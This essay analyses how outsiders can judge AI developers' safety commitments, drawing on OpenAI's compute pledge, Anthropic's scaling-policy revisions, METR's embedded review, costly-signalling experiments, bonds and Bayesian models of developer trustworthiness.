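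Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's computing budget never came close to the promised 20%.

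Most of Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. Ten months after making the commitment, OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power, so it would be a weak defence to say that the four years don't end until July 2027.

In August 2024, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 2023 promise, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. His wording differed from the 2023 promise in both amount and purpose.

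| Reading of the promise | Computing over four years | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread over the period | 20 | about 1% |
| 20 units running throughout | 80 | about 5% |
| 20% of everything, as in 2024 | 300 | 20% |

Altman's version is the largest, but it covers all safety work, which could include testing products before launch and filtering harmful requests. Any developer would pay for those to protect its sales. Altman gave no figure for what the alignment team had received.

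In the model, even a committed developer breaks a promise that turns out to be ruinous to keep, so a breach doesn't always show a lack of commitment. That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI well. OpenAI chose the size of its own promise seven months after ChatGPT had shown how much computing the company would need, and according to Fortune it refused requests for far less than it had promised. Confusion over how to count the 20% doesn't explain repeated refusals either. The episode is fairly strong evidence that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI's leaders put little value on this research when it competed with products.

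Outsiders know about the failure largely because a named team depended on the promise and its members talked about it after they left. No such team depends on a promise to delay some future model, so a developer can withdraw that promise much more easily.

### Promises that bind only if everyone joins

Some promises take effect only if every rival makes the same one. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, made in June 2026, as one of these, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in May 2023 that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

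A developer committed to safety has good reason to prefer a pledge that binds it only if its competitors are bound too. It loses little ground if everyone slows down together, and it avoids handing the lead to the least careful company. States use the same kind of condition in arms control. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still isn't in force.

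The pledge is nearly worthless as evidence about the developer because signing it costs so little. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer 75 and each of its five rivals has an 80% chance of joining. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected cost of signing is therefore at most 25, and it is actually lower because slowing down costs less when everyone does it. In the earlier model, every opportunist accepts a cost of up to 50, so all of them would sign.

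Outsiders can learn more from what a developer does to get its rivals to join a commitment. For example, it could let rivals inspect its training runs, or it could support a law that sets a definite limit. An opportunist counting on one rival to refuse would have no reason to make refusal harder.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus and its framework. By thezvi's reading, which paraphrases the filing, the company will unilaterally accept evaluators inside its offices but considers the rest of its programme for slowing the frontier useless unless the whole industry takes part. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company also warned investors that its precautions might let rivals without such limits improve their models faster.

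Figures in the same report help explain the reluctance. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, and since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of its sales. A company in that position can absorb a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic chose to make alone in November. A year without a new model would threaten most of its income while it still owed those payments. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the six-week delay about whether Anthropic would stop for a year.

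### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their two principles are that the limits should change over time and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

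Although that last sentence sounds unconditional, the statement sets no threshold and no means of enforcement, as Tech Trenches pointed out, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew, and he called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. A developer that disliked a limit could therefore argue that confidence had grown and raise the limit without breaking it.

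OpenAI suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. This already puts it at some disadvantage, because rivals can see how fast it is improving. But a leading company might be glad to advertise its progress. Perplexity scores also depend on the test text, so outsiders could compare developers only if they all used the same text.

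OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The complaint is reasonable, and a shared measure would help, but for now the statement should hardly change anyone's estimate of how trustworthy OpenAI is. It proposed no number, and neither did Altman and Brockman when they suggested limiting the growth of capabilities three and a half years earlier.

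### Learning or escaping

Developers wrote their first frameworks with little experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and some of the rules were bad. Anthropic's original policy called for full evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company extended this to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of the danger level, since a fixed list could miss new risks. A developer that never revised its framework would be applying 2023 rules to 2026 models. When it introduced the February version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

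An opportunist can give the same explanation, so outsiders need other signs, most obviously timing. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders it promised to protect its model weights against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many users getting round the model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees wouldn't much affect this. The argument may be right. People also tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, so honest revisions will cluster around that time too. Doubts that a developer had recorded months earlier, before it had to apply the rule, would be better evidence of learning.

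Advance notice matters because it lets staff and outsiders object while the old rule still holds. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on or before the day it takes effect. It announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day the new rules took effect, and version 3.1 followed on 2 April. At OpenAI, the former researcher Steven Adler found that the company's list of changes to its 2025 framework left out an important one, the end of a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models. If OpenAI dropped the requirement because of something it had learned, it had no obvious reason to leave the change off the list.

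Under the six-month interval, Anthropic still had to test its models. Its 2024 and 2025 revisions also added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for help with state weapons programmes, which suggests that the company was not only trying to loosen its commitments. Version 3.0 weakened the policy more plainly by replacing the duty to pause with two kinds of document. One is a roadmap of goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". The other is a risk report every three to six months, in which it must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. For its most capable models, outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must comment publicly on any report that it has heavily redacted.

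The reports could embarrass Anthropic, so they are worth more than an ordinary model report. But Anthropic only has to describe a danger in them, whereas the old rule required it to stop. A third party also checks each year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

The change had little legal effect on Anthropic. Just before California's law took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic explains that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, while statutes define the term differently. Whatever the motive, California can hold Anthropic to the framework, but the company can still rewrite its more detailed voluntary policy.

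The people who approve a revision may also gain from it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. This consultation doesn't give the trust a veto, and in thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust anyway. Nobody outside the company has to agree to a change, so Anthropic's following its own procedure in February is only weak evidence that it revised the policy because it had learned something rather than to get out of a commitment.

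## Making the cost visible and hard to take back

Developers could rewrite their promises so easily partly because they had left nothing with outsiders that they would lose by doing so. Outsiders often can't see whether a developer keeps a promise, although the earlier model assumed that they could. Suppose a developer receives the reward for being believed, R, when it makes a promise, and nobody can check what it does next. If R is 100 and keeping the promise costs 95, an opportunist makes the promise, ignores it and keeps the whole reward. A committed developer that values the extra safety at 30 would get 35 by keeping the promise and 100 by breaking it, so it also has reason to break it. The promise then doesn't help outsiders tell the two developers apart, even though keeping it would be expensive.

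### Four ways to attach a cost to a promise

Scholars of international relations have studied how a state can make a threat or promise believable when its rivals can't see its intentions. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways. A state can sink costs, by spending something it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that there are four, which differ in whether the sender bears the cost when it signals or afterwards, and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

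| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to test every model |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running tools that account for the chips in its data centres, year after year |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word | Research into models whose workings people can inspect |

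The examples come from CSET, which applied the four mechanisms to AI in 2023.

A pledge to test models costs a developer little beyond the testing if the developer keeps it. The pledge is credible only if breaking it would hurt the developer more than it would help. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise argues that if an aggressive state could gain enough by breaking a promise, it will feign restraint until it can secure that gain, and the loss of reputation won't stop it.

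A testing facility costs committed and uncommitted developers the same amount, whether or not they act on the test results, so it separates them only if the committed ones gain more from owning it. Chip accounting has a different weakness, which is that the developer can stop paying for it. Quek points out that a sender may also need to tie its hands, so that others believe it will pay the later installments.

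A reducible cost is money or effort spent now that makes a promise easier to keep later. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. This did almost nothing to help the United States win a war, but it lowered the cost of fighting one. An AI developer could build a high-security data centre before any of its models needed one. If a dangerous model arrived later, the developer would already have paid for much of what it had promised. A developer that intended to break the promise would get less use from the building.

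### How people responded to each kind of cost

In December 2017, Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had paid a cost it could never recover, while in the reducible version X would recover the full cost by carrying out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

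| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a small cost earned slightly lower credibility ratings than no cost, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek, following a conjecture of Fearon's, suggests that a half-hearted signal implies the sender isn't willing to send a stronger one. High costs clearly raised the ratings for sunk costs and tied hands, but for installment costs the difference between no cost and a high cost was small enough to be due to chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

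Reducible costs had the largest effect mainly because their free version had the lowest rating. All four threats in the cost-0 column were free, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording itself must have influenced participants. At a cost of 10, the reducible and tied-hands versions gave X the same incentives, since X would end up 10 worse off by backing down and no worse off by fighting. Participants rated them almost equally, at 4.95 and 4.91.

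The experimenter also told participants the exact cost, whereas outsiders judging AI developers have to find it out. The ratings measure what convinces people, which is not always what separates honest senders from bluffers. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but the people receiving the threat backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

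### Three checks on a claimed sacrifice

An outsider can't credit a developer with a sacrifice without some evidence of what it planned, what it did and whether it stuck to its decision.

| Claimed sacrifice | Could outsiders see the original plan? | Can they see that the act took place? | Could the developer quietly reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | No, only the company knew the start date | Partly, through its prospectus | Yes, until it released the model |
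| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | No | Yes | No, because a general release is public |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Yes, from the court record | Yes | Partly, since a new contract could be secret |
| OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing | Yes, though the wording was ambiguous | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research | Yes, if staff would otherwise use them at once | No | Yes |

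The Pentagon refusal is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a hostile customer recorded its side of the dispute and a judge examined both sides. Outsiders had no such evidence for OpenAI's promise, which included a number and a deadline, and they had no way to measure the computing power.

A developer could make its plans checkable by registering them before deciding to change them. It might give an evaluator its schedule for each major training run and release, or publish a digital fingerprint of the schedule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. When it later announced a delay, it could reveal the original schedule. But it could cheat by registering an unrealistically early date and claiming credit for missing it, so outsiders would need schedules from many runs to see how often dates slip for ordinary reasons.

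How a company presents a reversal can affect whether outsiders notice it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time one of its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy lacked the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise had covered.

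The main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the removal of that promise. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it, so the company hadn't hidden the change. But a customer or official who read only the main version history would have missed it. Developers could prevent this by listing every removed promise there.

### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR has come closer than any other outside group to showing the public what happens inside a frontier developer. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it.

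Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

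METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed mainly on a benchmark index. Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

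Access mattered because, as thezvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's.

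METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report, published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate slightly under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

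The numerical gap is small, and the private report also described its estimate as more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure below two, because its remaining promises to wait apply only once progress has doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading, that Anthropic had already crossed the framework's threshold, although the framework and METR use different baselines. Nobody outside the company could have raised the question without access to the private report.

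Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages. The published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

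Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but an opportunistic developer could give them too. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

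The review is more useful as information than as evidence that Anthropic is committed. Two weeks before a share sale, a finding that the company was improving its products twice as fast may have pleased investors. The finding that its public report had understated the acceleration was less welcome, and Anthropic risked a finding like that by letting METR read both versions. But an opportunistic developer with the same right to redact might well have taken that risk too.

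### Evaluators who stay

The autumn review had an end date, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about internal matters. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, and committed Anthropic to doing so. McCandlish said METR's review had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it.

Anthropic began carrying out the pledge in October. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask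 METR to remove only certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe each kind of removal and dispute it.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on the middle of Anthropic's three tiers receive less information but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

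The arrangement combines two of Quek's mechanisms: installment costs, because staff will spend time on the evaluators for as long as the evaluators stay, and tied hands, because expelling them would cause a public argument. The new terms are stricter on paper than those of the autumn review. Much of what Anthropic removed in November concerned the causes of its acceleration, and it could now remove that material only if it fell into one of the agreed categories. Far more evidence in METR's next report would show that the pledge had an effect, but it will have changed little if Anthropic stretches "model architecture" to cover the same material.

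OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, but UA.News reported only the promise, when METR's researchers already had their laptops. OpenAI has also allowed outside investigations of particular problems, such as METR's work on the Hugging Face attack in August, but these cover only a limited period, and the company knows when one is under way. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor but doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company. WPXI reported that Amodei's November essay asked Congress to require evaluators with "employee-like access" by law. A law would remove most of the pledge's value as a signal, since every developer would have to comply, but it would let outsiders check many other promises.

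### Filings and compulsory audits

A prospectus gives outsiders a different kind of assurance. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company for their losses if its registration documents misstate an important fact, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering, so inventing a training delay in the filing would have created a serious legal risk that an essay by its chief executive doesn't usually carry.

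But the law protects investors, so it works best on facts that affect the share price. A company that shortened a safety delay by two weeks might not have to tell anyone. Descriptions of future plans, which usually come with warnings that they may change, are also harder to sue over than statements about the past. Anthropic's filing is therefore good evidence that by October it had put off the run, but poor evidence of how long it will wait.

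Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require, don't by themselves separate trustworthy developers from opportunists, because both have to undergo them. But they make it harder to break other promises unnoticed. If an auditor checks whether a company ran the tests it reported, an opportunist that planned to skip them must either run them or risk exposure. How much this helps depends on how often the auditor would catch a breach.

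### Designing a test with a bond

A developer could deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it for breaking a stated promise. This is a reducible cost, because the developer pays at once and recovers the money by keeping its word. Take the promise that costs 95 to keep, with R at 100 and the committed developer's extra value for safety at 30. As before, the developer receives the reward when it makes the promise, and suppose it also posts a bond of 200. An inspector has a 60% chance of detecting a broken promise and a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach when the developer has kept its promise.

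The table shows each developer's expected gain if outsiders fully trust anyone who posts the bond.

| Choice | Opportunist | Committed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Post the bond and keep the promise | 100 − 95 − 10 = −5 | 100 + 30 − 95 − 10 = 25 |
| Post the bond and break the promise | 100 − 120 = −20 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Post nothing | 0 | 0 |

Only the committed developer posts the bond, so outsiders are right to trust any company that does. Writing F for the bond, d for the chance of catching a breach, f for the chance of a false finding, x for the cost of keeping the promise and b for the committed developer's extra value for safety, the test separates the two types when

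dF > R

and

R < x + fF < R + b

The condition dF > R stops an opportunist from posting the bond and cheating. The other condition makes keeping the promise too expensive for an opportunist but affordable for a committed developer. If the promise cost only 30 to keep, every opportunist would post the bond and comply. Outsiders would still get the conduct they had asked for, but they could not learn the company's type from the bond.

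Better inspection allows a smaller bond. The bond has to exceed about 167 if the chance of detection is 60%, and 500 if it is 20%. At 10% it would have to exceed 1,000, but a committed developer would refuse to post more than 700 because of the risk of a false finding, so no bond works.

If being trusted were worth $8 billion to a leading developer, about 3% of the rise in Anthropic's value on 30 November, the bond would have to exceed $13 billion even with a 60% chance of detection. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. At the same chance of detection, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter a company only from breaches worth less than $600,000 to it.

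A bond would also make it expensive for a developer to weaken a promise before keeping it became difficult. The deposit would be tied to the promise's wording on the day the developer paid, so publishing a new version of the framework wouldn't get the money back. But a developer that found a genuine mistake in its rule would have to follow the bad rule or lose the deposit. A fixed term of a year or two would limit that problem, though the bond would then prove less about the distant future. The terms would need to define a breach that an inspector could recognise, such as training a named model before an evaluator had confirmed a particular safeguard, because a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards would lead to lawsuits over whether the developer had broken it.

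### Voluntary pledges with penalties

A company can also accept a penalty without depositing any money. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize and choose whether to bind themselves. In each round, safe work costs more and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

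If the chance of disaster is high enough, even selfish developers end up working safely. If it is low enough, unsafe work is better for everybody because the benefits arrive sooner. In the range between, safety would be better overall, but competition pushes both developers towards unsafe work. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, this range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, it covers disaster probabilities from about 33% to 78%.

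A regulator that punished all unsafe work would help within the range but suppress useful risk-taking below it, and might not know in advance which situation applied. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then works unsafely, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A rival that punishes also slows itself down. A developer that never commits can take risks without punishment.

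One type of developer in the model behaves exactly like an opportunist, joining the agreement and always working unsafely. Punishment reduces what this developer gains by joining. According to Han and colleagues, voluntary commitments backed by sanctions lead to socially beneficial results in all the short races they considered, and voluntary pledges need some enforcement to be effective. This supports pledges with penalties attached more than the voluntary pledges AI developers now make.

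Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI companies:

- Punishers can tell that a committed developer has worked unsafely. Frontier developers do most of their work where rivals can't see it.
- A disaster destroys only the gains of the developers who took the risk. Han and colleagues' lower limit, below which unsafe work is better for everybody, would move if a disaster also killed people outside the race.
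- The race is short and the main version has two developers, who always work safely under the same conditions or never do. In the earlier model on which this one builds, the region where selfish developers choose safety disappeared as the number of competitors grew.
- Successful strategies spread because others copy them. A handful of large companies may not have time to learn this way.

The model is also about whether penalties change conduct, which is a different question from whether a pledge reveals which developers are committed. Penalties severe enough to make everyone comply would make the race safer but would not help outsiders identify the committed developers.

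### Secrecy, access and motive

Some of the evidence that would convince outsiders could also do harm. A full account of how Anthropic sped up its research might help a less careful company do the same, and a detailed description of a developer's security would help thieves. CSET noted this tension between transparency as a signal and the need for privacy and security. Letting a trusted body see the material and publish only its verdict reduces the harm, but outsiders then have to rely on that one body's judgment. A second evaluator with the same access could catch the first one's mistakes. thezvi goes further and urges Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's report.

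Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs to do this work. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR's researchers are there because Anthropic lets them in.

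METR's record so far gives some reassurance. In May 2026, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, it wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access after that. The criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than a clean report would have been, and the added access is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour. But neither has been tested by a METR finding that threatened to stop a major launch, and companies can choose evaluators whose criticism they expect to tolerate.

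Even a perfect audit could confirm that a company planned to begin training in November and began in January without showing whether it waited for safety or because its computers were late. Outsiders can apply the signalling test without knowing the company's motives, but they need to know what the wait cost beyond any delay that business reasons would have caused anyway. Researchers with employee-level access could learn a lot about that from planning documents and from the people who made the decision. However, METR has agreed to cover Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so its reports might not estimate what a safety measure cost the company.

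## Combining the evidence into a judgement about larger stakes

An evaluator with good access could confirm that a developer kept a promise, and perhaps estimate what it gave up to do so. Most outsiders also want to know whether the developer would give up far more than it ever has, for instance by halting a model worth $100 billion to it. No developer has publicly faced that choice, so outsiders have to combine the evidence from smaller cases and judge how much it tells them about larger ones.

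### Adding up one record

The table lists four things an invented developer did in three years. For each, it shows made-up rates at which each type of developer would do the same, and the updated probability that this developer is committed, starting from 50%.

| What the developer did | Committed developers | Opportunists | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "committed" so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
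| Kept all its testing and reporting promises | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Dropped a promise to pause before it applied | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Withheld a finished model for two months | 60% | 20% | 3 | 64% |
| Turned away a customer that wanted a safeguard removed | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 82% |

The four ratios multiply to 4.5. An outsider who started at 20% would end at 53%. An outsider who started at 50% but forgot the dropped promise, which broke no rule, would double the combined ratio to 9 and end at 90%.

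Small errors in the rates also multiply. If opportunists would have done each of the last two things 30% of the time instead of 20%, the combined ratio is 2 and the final probability is 67%.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one describes developers that have already done everything in the rows above it. An opportunist that withheld a model to look careful is probably more willing than other opportunists to turn away an awkward customer, for the same reason. If so, 20% is too low for the last row.

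### Three sacrifices before a share sale

The error is worst when one motive could explain all the evidence. Suppose a developer about to sell shares to the public withholds a model, turns away a customer and delays a training run, all within six months. Suppose also that committed developers make each of these sacrifices 90% of the time. Among opportunists about to sell shares, 30% believe that investors will pay more for a careful company, and this group also makes each sacrifice 90% of the time. The other 70% make none.

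About 90% of committed developers would make a given sacrifice, against 27% of opportunists, a ratio of 3.3. Seeing one sacrifice therefore raises the probability that a developer is committed from 50% to 77%. Seeing two more leaves it at 77%, because the same 30% of opportunists account for all three sacrifices. About 73% of committed developers make all three, against 22% of opportunists, so the ratio is still 3.3. Multiplying three ratios of 3.3 would give 37 and a probability of 97%, but that wrongly treats the sacrifices as independent evidence.

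A further sacrifice is stronger evidence when the suspected motive can't explain it. Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed its next training run in the same year that it sold shares, so an outsider should hesitate to count both in full, because the sale could explain both. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms invited a blacklisting that could have spoiled the sale, and when it held back the first Claude in 2022, a listing was years away. Those two decisions should each get their own likelihood ratio, although fear of losing staff could explain more than one of the four.

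Amodei presents the steps he announced on 30 November as a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in the law he wants Congress to pass, so by his own account they share a purpose. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. That would give an opportunist hoping to shape the law a reason to take all the steps together. But Anthropic had decided on the training delay before the elections, so this motive explains the 14-day rule and the timing of the essay better than it explains the delay.

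### From $1 billion to $100 billion

So far a developer has been either committed or not, but a forecast about larger stakes needs the price at which each developer would give way. Suppose 20% of developers would never break a safety promise. Each of the rest has a breaking price, and the chance that this price exceeds t billion dollars is 0.1/t, for t of at least 0.1. All of them would therefore keep a promise that costs $100 million, one in ten would keep one that costs $1 billion, and one in a thousand would keep one that costs $100 billion. Altogether,

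chance of holding at t = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1/t

Among 1,000 developers, 280 hold at $1 billion, 208 hold at $10 billion and about 201 hold at $100 billion. The chance that a particular developer would hold at $100 billion is about 20% before any evidence, about 72% (201/280) after it has held at $1 billion, and about 97% (201/208) after it has held at $10 billion.

These numbers look very encouraging, because a single $1 billion sacrifice gives an outsider most of the evidence needed to trust a developer when the stakes are larger. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had an expected cost of about $1 billion, and holding back Mythos may have cost it somewhat more.

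But these encouraging figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that 20% of developers would never break a promise, whatever it cost them. If only 2% were like that, a developer that kept a $1 billion promise would have an 18% chance of keeping a $100 billion one, and a developer that kept a $10 billion promise would have a 70% chance. If every developer had a breaking price, the chances would be 1% and 10%. We can't check the 20% by watching promises that cost $10 billion or less, because a developer that would break at $50 billion keeps those promises too.

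### Opportunists who see the larger prize coming

The calculation also assumes that a developer with a low breaking price will break any promise that costs more than that. But an opportunist that expects a much bigger opportunity later may keep the small promises so that it is trusted when the opportunity arrives. Suppose breaking the final promise will be worth $100 billion, but only if regulators, staff and customers have left the developer free to act. Keeping the two earlier promises, at a total cost of $11 billion, is then a good investment if it raises the opportunist's chance of having that freedom by more than 11 percentage points.

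If all the breakable developers reason this way, they all hold at $1 billion and at $10 billion. The outsider then learns nothing from seeing a developer hold at either level, and the chance that the developer holds at $100 billion falls back to about 20%. The table shows the cases in between.

| Share of breakable developers that foresee the prize | Chance of holding at $100 billion, after holding at $1 billion | After holding at $10 billion |
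|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 97% |
| One in ten | 57% | 70% |
| Half | 31% | 33% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Much of the effect of foresight appears when only a few developers have it. If one breakable developer in ten is playing a long game, the 97% drops to 70%. In the lower rows, the figure is almost the same whether the developer has given up $1 billion or $10 billion.

OpenAI refused its alignment team the computing power it had publicly promised, and xAI released a model that failed the company's honesty limit a week after setting that limit. A developer that was behaving well only until the stakes were higher would have kept both promises, so these two companies were plainly not following that strategy. But their breaches are little evidence about developers whose records are still good. With short-sighted companies ruled out, those that remain are a mixture of developers that would never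 break their commitments and developers that are waiting to do so.

For that group, it is probably better to assume foresight, because the leading companies talk openly about larger future gains. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Anthropic in its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* as telling investors that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei also wrote in November that AI might soon be able to build its own successor. A company that expects decisive gains within a few years doesn't need much patience to give up $1 billion now.

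The best objection is that a farsighted opportunist should be unwilling to give up its lead. If the first company to build self-improving AI gets most of the gains, then a six-week delay is the one sacrifice an opportunist would avoid, though it would readily give up cash. On this view, Anthropic's delays are better evidence of trustworthiness than you would conclude from their dollar cost.

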